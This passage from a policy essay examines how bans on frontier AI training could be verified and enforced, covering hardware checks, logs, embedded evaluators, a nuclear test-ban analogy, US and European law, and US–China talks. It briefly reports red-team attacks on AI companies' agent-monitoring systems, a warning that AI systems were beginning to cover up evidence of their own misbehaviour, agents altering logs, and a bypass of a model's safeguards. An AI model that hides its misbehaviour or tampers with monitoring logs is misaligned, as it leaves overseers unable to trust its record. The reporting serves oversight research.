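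Foreign governments may not accept such features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in its H20 chips, which the company denied having. Under the RAND paper's proposal, several parties would have to approve any enforcement that the chips themselves carry out. The paper also considers devices that inspectors could attach to existing equipment, such as taps on the cables between chips. Both countries could examine a tap's design before anyone installed it, and nobody would have to replace millions of older chips. But the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips, and researchers have not yet shown that they can tell from intercepted traffic what a cluster was doing.

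Baker and colleagues expect it to remain possible to circumvent the hardware methods until there is substantial progress on these problems. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but a plausible answer is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived a determined attack. Their paper had not been peer reviewed.

### Why method is harder to check than size

Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer has a model make four attempts at each task and trains it on only one, generation accounts for eight of every 14 operations, or 57%. Its share of the chips' time is larger, because generating one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. If generation runs at 10% of peak speed and training at 40%, generation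 takes 84% of the time.

For most of such a run, the chips do much the same work as they would when serving customers. The main physical difference is that the developer keeps sending them updated weights, and this traffic is small when each update changes only part of the model. Repeating a segment of the run is also harder, because inspectors would need every attempt and score, as well as the programs or websites the model practised on, which may have changed since.

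AI assistance with research leaves no distinct physical trace. When an engineer at Anthropic asks Claude to improve training code, the chips do the same kind of work as when a customer asks for help with a website. A power meter could not distinguish Khanna's closed loop from heavy customer use.

An inspector therefore has to rely on the company's own records. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, the agency could require a company to block its capability researchers from using a new model during the wait. Inspectors would then check a list of permissions and look into the exceptions, instead of reading millions of exchanges. The exemption for safety research makes this harder, because a safety researcher with access could pass the model's suggestions to a capability researcher in conversation. For Khanna's ban, the useful records would be those showing when people opened and approved the model's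 work.

To check the rule against training on a model's written reasoning, inspectors would also need to confirm that the scoring code they see is the code the company ran. A hash of the code, recorded when each run begins, would let them do that.

But logs are only as trustworthy as the systems that store them. If an AI agent can alter the logs, a company may unknowingly give an inspector a false account of how it built a model. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents, and reported several new vulnerabilities in March. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities in October. That month METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect logging tools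 as carefully as their most sensitive systems. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says it has used the delay to its next model partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in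 advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

METR's study, which found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, is the best evidence so far of the value of inside access. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Infobae reported that METR also arrived at a higher figure than Anthropic had published with a recent model, because METR could include unreleased models. An outsider limited to public documents would have relied on the understated account and the lower figure.

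Inspectors learn less from questioning staff when they cannot also check the data, because someone who breaks a rule without realising it cannot report it. For a review in October 2025, METR had existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier research had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work.

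Interviews are more useful for exposing deliberate concealment, because several people have to remember the same false story. A run on 10,000 chips involves engineers, data-centre staff and managers, any of whom might contradict the others or use a whistleblower programme. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblowing as the methods closest to being ready. They say nobody knows how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

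METR still had less access for the speed-up study than an inspector would need. According to the passages Zvi quotes, the interviews covered topics agreed beforehand and left out particularly sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. The company could also redact anything it wanted from the public report. Those limits may be reasonable for a voluntary study, but a statute would need to let inspectors demand documents and send the agency an unredacted report.

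The October arrangement also excludes the models' architecture. Evaluators would need to know it to repeat a segment of training, so they could not carry out Shavit's test themselves. They are better able to check a method rule, by reading scoring code or seeing who has permission to use a new model.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that the six would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, but Krell points out that those teams are bigger and have decades of practice. Even large teams miss things. In 2012, about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none had a desk in the unit whose traders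 built up positions that lost more than $6 billion.

The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and Reuters found that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on its access. The biosecurity group SecureBio, which has a lower level of access at Anthropic, still needs the company's approval to publish. Under a training ban, the agency should choose and pay the evaluators.

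Evaluators also create a security risk, because they know things that rivals and foreign governments want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Arms-control inspectors have checked compliance with a numerical limit using only rough measurements. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans had no instruments at the Soviet test site, so they estimated the size of each explosion from seismic waves that reached detectors thousands of kilometres away.

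Analysts converted the strength of the seismic waves into kilotons using a formula based mostly on American tests in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the colder, more rigid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them efficiently. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore measured about 0.35 higher on the magnitude scale than the same explosion in Nevada. Because the scale is logarithmic, an analyst who ignored this difference would have overestimated the yield of a Soviet test by a factor of more than two.

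The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Many seismologists replied that the tests were consistent with the limit once estimates accounted for the local rock. In 1986 the CIA changed how it estimated the size of Soviet tests, which lowered its figures by about 20%. The Senate still had not approved the treaty, partly because the administration said that nobody could verify compliance well enough. Remote estimates were then uncertain by about a factor of two, so a test that appeared to be 150 kilotons might have been between 75 and 300.

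The two governments settled much of the argument by experiment. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to an American test in Nevada, and a month later American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan. The Americans buried a cable close to the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave the power of the explosion to within about 30%. Both sides also recorded the tests on distant seismic stations, so they could check the remote estimates against the local measurements and correct the formula used to make them. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurements at the larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

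The negotiators also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because the exact size of a nuclear explosion is difficult to predict. A law that limits training to 10^25 operations will need a similar allowance, at least for companies that stop the run and report the breach.

Remote estimates of training runs are at roughly the stage that seismic estimates of nuclear tests had reached in the 1970s. Analysts can estimate the size of a run from chips, time and power, but they depend on assumptions about efficiency that only the company can confirm. A joint experiment to test these estimates would be cheap compared with a nuclear test. A developer could train several models of different sizes, or serve customers with the same chips, while inspectors estimated the number of operations using only meters and network taps. The developer would then show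 the inspectors its logs. After enough trials, they would know how far off their estimates usually were and in which direction.

A hidden training run would be harder to detect than a large nuclear test. Seismic stations around the world can pick up a large nuclear explosion wherever it happens, but a training run in an unregistered building sends out no signal that a distant station could detect, so inspectors would first have to find the building.

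### What would show that verification is good enough

Whether a forbidden training run can be detected reliably enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm leads only to a site visit, inspectors can tolerate many mistakes, but evidence used to send someone to prison has to be close to certain. An agency should therefore publish how often each detection method misses forbidden runs and how often it flags lawful ones.

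An agency can measure those rates only by testing inspectors against people who are trying to cheat. It could pay an independent team to hide forbidden runs among ordinary work in a real data centre, with the owner's consent. The inspectors would not be told when the runs would happen or how many there would be. If they found all 29 hidden runs in a test, the agency could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten runs of that kind. Each trial at 10^25 operations would use about $14 million of chip time, so the agency could do most trials at a hundredth of that size and a few at full scale to see whether the error rates were similar.

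The inspectors would also have to be quick. Under Shavit's design, they could find out that a company had broken the rule at some time in the past few months. That is enough for a prosecution and might deter a company with assets to lose, but by then the model would exist and someone might have copied it. To prevent anyone from creating a system that nobody could control, inspectors would have to detect the run before it reached the threshold, which on 100,000 chips means within about three days.

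To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, an agency could use a register, power readings and cloud records to find most runs far above 10^25 operations in data centres it already knows about, if companies had to keep transcripts and failing to produce one was an offence. To test convincingly whether forbidden methods can be detected, an evaluation team could, with the company's permission, have a few employees secretly use a new model for capability research during the waiting period and see whether the embedded evaluators noticed. No company appears to have tried this, though METR's two exercises against monitoring systems came close. If the evaluators caught only the careless employees, legislators would have good reason to make the waiting period a condition of a licence, because an agency can withdraw a licence on weaker evidence than a criminal court requires.

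## Who could impose a ban, and would training move elsewhere?

Detecting a training run is useful only if a government has validly made that run unlawful. In the United States, Congress or a state legislature could do this, and the Constitution limits them in different ways.

### The American states

Since January 2026, Texas has barred developers in the state from building AI that encourages people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The law applies only to developers who intend that result, and the penalties are civil fines, so it is much milder than the original Tennessee bill, which would have created a felony.

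A state could go further and forbid large training runs within its borders. But frontier companies spread their work across several states. If California banned runs above 10^25 operations, a company with engineers in San Francisco and chips in Texas could argue that the training happened in Texas. It could also move the people who manage the run to Seattle without moving the chips.

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not favour its own businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs bred in cramped pens in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost, but the justices refused to strike down the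 law for that reason alone.

A state could copy the pork law by banning the sale of any model trained in a forbidden way, wherever the training took place. This would probably be more likely to survive a court challenge than fining a Texan company for what it did in Texas. But it wouldn't affect a model that a company kept for its own research, which is the situation Amodei's waiting period is meant for.

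### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, and the White House wants it to. According to *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws* (Reyner, 2026), officials argue that AI development crosses state lines and is closely tied to national security and foreign policy. The table lists the main attempts to override state laws and draws mostly on *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

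| Attempt | Effect on a state ban on training | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Would probably have blocked it | The Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99–1, in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Federal lawyers could sue the state, and it could lose some broadband money | In force |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Would block it | A recommendation to Congress |
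| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Would have blocked it for three years | Its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement (July 2026) | Would claim that federal law overrides conflicting state rules | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Probably none | Under revision |

The only one of these in force is an executive order, which can direct federal lawyers but can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued this since the order was issued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court seems to have ruled on the administration's theory yet.

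A lawsuit can still lead a state to change its law before any court rules. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May, while challenges from xAI and the Justice Department were undecided. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because legislators had already postponed the Act once. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements.

The White House framework would rule out a state ban on training, since it recommends that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is much narrower. Its July text would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws in the same three areas, according to The News International. A ban on training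 falls outside these areas, so it would probably remain in force under either bill.

Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). A state that banned self-improvement could then argue that its law was stricter and should stand. Trahan has not published the full text, and her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

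Some defenders of state power over AI would not use it to ban training. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The danger that Sanders and Casar describe is that kind of risk.

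### Congress's power over commerce and property

Congress almost certainly has the power to ban frontier training. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid two California patients from using cannabis that had never been sold or crossed a state line, because home growing in general could affect the national market. Training a model on imported chips for customers in every state is much more obviously commerce. The same reasoning would probably cover even a hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model for his own use.

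Companies might also demand compensation, since the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. They would have a weak case if the law only forbade a use of their property. When Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, Peter Mugler's brewery lost about three-quarters of its value, and the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. A company would have a better claim if the government ordered it to destroy a finished model that was lawful when the company trained it.

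Getting enough votes is a much bigger obstacle. By the latest count from Lau and colleagues, Democrats would still need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

### Whether training is protected speech

The most serious constitutional challenge to a clearly worded ban would be based on the First Amendment. The argument starts with two disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it.

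Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, two to one, and struck down the rules requiring him to get a license because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's opinion is not binding precedent.

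Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Ruling in his case in April 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should also consider what a program does when someone runs it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

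Someone challenging a training ban would build on these cases to argue that the training software engineers write is speech. They would add that the resulting model generates text, and the Supreme Court has held that creating information counts as speech, as publishing it does. They would conclude that forbidding the training suppresses speech before it exists, much as banning printing presses above a certain size would.

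The usual reply comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War. Under that ruling, the government may restrict conduct that includes some expression if the law serves an important interest other than suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than that interest requires. In 2001 an appeals court used similar reasoning against Eric Corley, whose magazine had published a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld the ban because it targeted the unlocking.

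The bans would fare differently under this test. A limit of 10^25 operations applies regardless of a model's output, so a court would probably apply the *O'Brien* test, and preventing a catastrophe is plainly an important interest. The dispute would be over whether a milder rule, such as compulsory testing, could protect people equally well. Tennessee's proposed felony of training AI to provide emotional support targeted models based on what they would output to people. Judges usually strike down such laws unless the government has an exceptionally strong reason and no narrower option.

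The draft international agreement's ban on research into more efficient training would be its hardest part to defend in an American court, at least if it stopped people from publishing papers. The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill would need clear criteria and deadlines for licensing, because judges distrust officials who can delay or refuse speech at will.

Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI systems, and most have written about a model's answers or the publication of its weights rather than its training. In 2023, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replied in 2024 that the output isn't protected speech because no person is communicating through it. Alan Rozenshtein has argued that there is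 no general right to distribute model weights, which are numbers that people don't read. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's replies as speech.

Salib's position seems stronger on training. A person can read source code and learn from it, but a compute cap mostly restricts running chips. The Supreme Court also gave the government wide discretion on national security in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, so that law burdened far more speech than a cap on training would. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a training ban.

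### The export-control order of June 2026

The federal government took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market on 12 June 2026 without a new statute. A Commerce Department letter barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone until 1 July.

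David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor known flaws that other public models could also find.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can privately tell a company it now needs a licence for a particular export, and that the requirement takes effect at once. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter's requirement applied to foreigners from every country.

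It is doubtful that the law extends that far. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce itself explained in 2016 that giving someone only potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could respond that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy, or that some answers are themselves controlled technology. A legal-software company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

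The order also faced few procedural checks. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court.

Commerce could not use the export rules to ban a training run outright, because nothing is exported if American citizens train a model in Texas and keep it there. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a model's weights fit those rules better than access to the model does, and that controlling the weights would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Commerce could therefore bar many of a laboratory's researchers from handling a model during training. That would badly disrupt the run, but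 a team of citizens and permanent residents could lawfully finish it, so a full ban on training would require an act of Congress.

### Scientific freedom in Europe

European constitutions protect research more explicitly than the American one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and also protects the freedom to run a business. Governments can restrict both freedoms, but the restriction must be set out in law, leave the core of the right intact, and be proportionate to a genuine public aim. A court would ask whether the ban could achieve its aim and whether a milder measure would work as well. A cap that left smaller models lawful would pass much more easily than a halt to all work on language models.

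The EU would also need a legal basis in its treaties. It passed the AI Act mainly under its power to make rules for the single market. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted outright product bans on that basis, as it did in 2004 for snus, a kind of oral tobacco. A ban on training a model that nobody intends to sell would be harder to present as a market rule.

Germany's constitution gives parliament a general power to limit by statute most of the rights it guarantees, but not freedom of research. Parliament can restrict research only to protect another constitutional value, such as life, health or human dignity. In November 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this standard to strict rules on genetically modified crops, including those grown in scientific field trials. It upheld the rules and accepted that parliament could guard against long-term risks about which scientists were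 still uncertain.

That ruling would help a German government defend an AI law, because nobody can prove in advance how dangerous the next model will be. But the crop rules regulated research without forbidding it. Germany has banned some other research outright, and creating human embryos for study has been a crime there since 1991. It is also unclear how much of AI companies' work the protection for research covers. German courts define research as a serious and systematic attempt to find the truth, which may include a company's experiments but not a routine training run to update a product.

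### What ties frontier training to a few countries

After a national ban, the companies it covers could train their models abroad, or foreign companies it doesn't cover could catch up. A government can do much more about the first problem than the second.

A company can move its staff abroad more easily than a data centre. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, which few countries besides the United States and China could soon supply at one site. A run at the Sanders–Casar threshold needs only a tenth as many chips for a month, and a company could rent those in many places. A low threshold therefore prevents more training at home, but the smaller runs it bans are easier to move abroad.

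The United States also has influence over the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but American export rules already cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Congress could block sales of these chips to any country that hosted forbidden training runs. It could also apply the ban to Americans and American companies abroad, provided the statute is explicit, because courts otherwise presume that a law applies only within the United States.

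Germany tried something similar with stem cells. Its Stem Cell Act of 2002 left German scientists afraid of prosecution for helping colleagues abroad with experiments that were illegal at home. In 2008, parliament limited the offence to work inside Germany, largely because the threat of prosecution was cutting German researchers off from international projects.

But controls on chips have gaps. Chinese developers have been renting restricted chips in data centres outside China, and the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to curb this. The department had also approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, according to licensing records released in November by a House committee chairman and reported by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its shipments of the H200, the best chip that China may buy under licence.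 If all those chips had worked together at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, they could have finished a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 16 days, but they would have been split among about two dozen companies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips, which he describes as "probably many years behind", though he has a political interest in saying so (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

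The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than that. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate was about the same. Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but gave no source.

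If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept their pace, the American lead would be gone in roughly seven months. It would probably last longer, because Chinese developers would have less new American work to learn from. So a ban lasting several years would leave China ahead unless China stopped too. This is a strong argument against a long ban by one country, but besides moving work elsewhere, such a ban would still delay the world's most capable model.

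### What scientists did when governments restricted other research

When President Bush limited federal funding for stem-cell research in 2001, some American scientists left, the best known being Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in England that year. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated that American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35% to 40% below what they would otherwise have expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, led by elite American universities and by Americans working with foreign partners.

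Much of the work also moved within the United States. Aaron Levine, who studies science policy, found that stem-cell scientists who changed jobs were more likely than other biomedical researchers to choose states with permissive rules, such as California. Restrictions do influence where researchers work, but AI researchers may find it harder to move. Bush's policy left privately funded stem-cell work legal, and a biologist can start again with a fairly modest laboratory, while an AI researcher who emigrates cannot bring 100,000 chips with her.

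The safest way to prevent relocation is for every country to adopt the same ban, and the closest attempt in biology failed. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to draft a treaty against cloning babies. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to allow this research and would not agree. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

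In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration that called on countries to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain said it would continue to allow research cloning.

Negotiators failed to agree on a ban on reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone wanted, because some of them held out for a broader ban. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its supporters insisted on combining a ban on uncontrollable systems with strict limits on ordinary frontier models. The lack of a cloning treaty did little harm, however. Dozens of countries passed their own bans, and nobody is known to have cloned a baby. These national bans worked fairly well because hardly any government or investor wanted reproductive cloning, whereas many want more capable AI.

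### The US–China dialogue on AI

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but apparently not about limits on training. They held their first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share.

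Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The clearest result was an understanding that people should always be involved in major military decisions. Bessent announced it on American television, but neither government put it in a written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. In the same week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

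The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next dialogue was due on 27 November, but no account of it seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. An agreement to forbid large training runs would also need verification, which neither government has publicly offered.

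### Evidence to look for in 2027

The Commerce Department's November rule could provide a rough test of how much access to chips limits where training can happen. If the rule stops Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad, their models should fall further behind over the following year. A gap that grew from seven months to 12 or more would suggest that a country controlling the chips can prevent much of the relocation. If the gap stayed the same, Chinese developers either kept renting the chips despite the rule or could manage without them. Investigators would need the data centres' customer records to tell which.

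Congress could also measure relocation directly before passing any ban, by requiring American companies to report where they do each training run above 10^25 operations and where they have contracted for future computing power. If most of the computing power contracted for 2028 and 2029 were abroad, companies could easily escape a domestic ban.

A court will have to decide whether AI training is protected speech. A narrow state law would be the quickest way to get a ruling, because a company could challenge it as soon as the governor signed it. For example, a ban on training runs above 10^27 operations would affect very few companies and wouldn't depend on the content of model outputs. If judges upheld it under the *O'Brien* test, Congress would know that a size limit could survive a First Amendment challenge. A ruling that training is fully protected speech would push legislators towards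 regulating chips and data centres instead.
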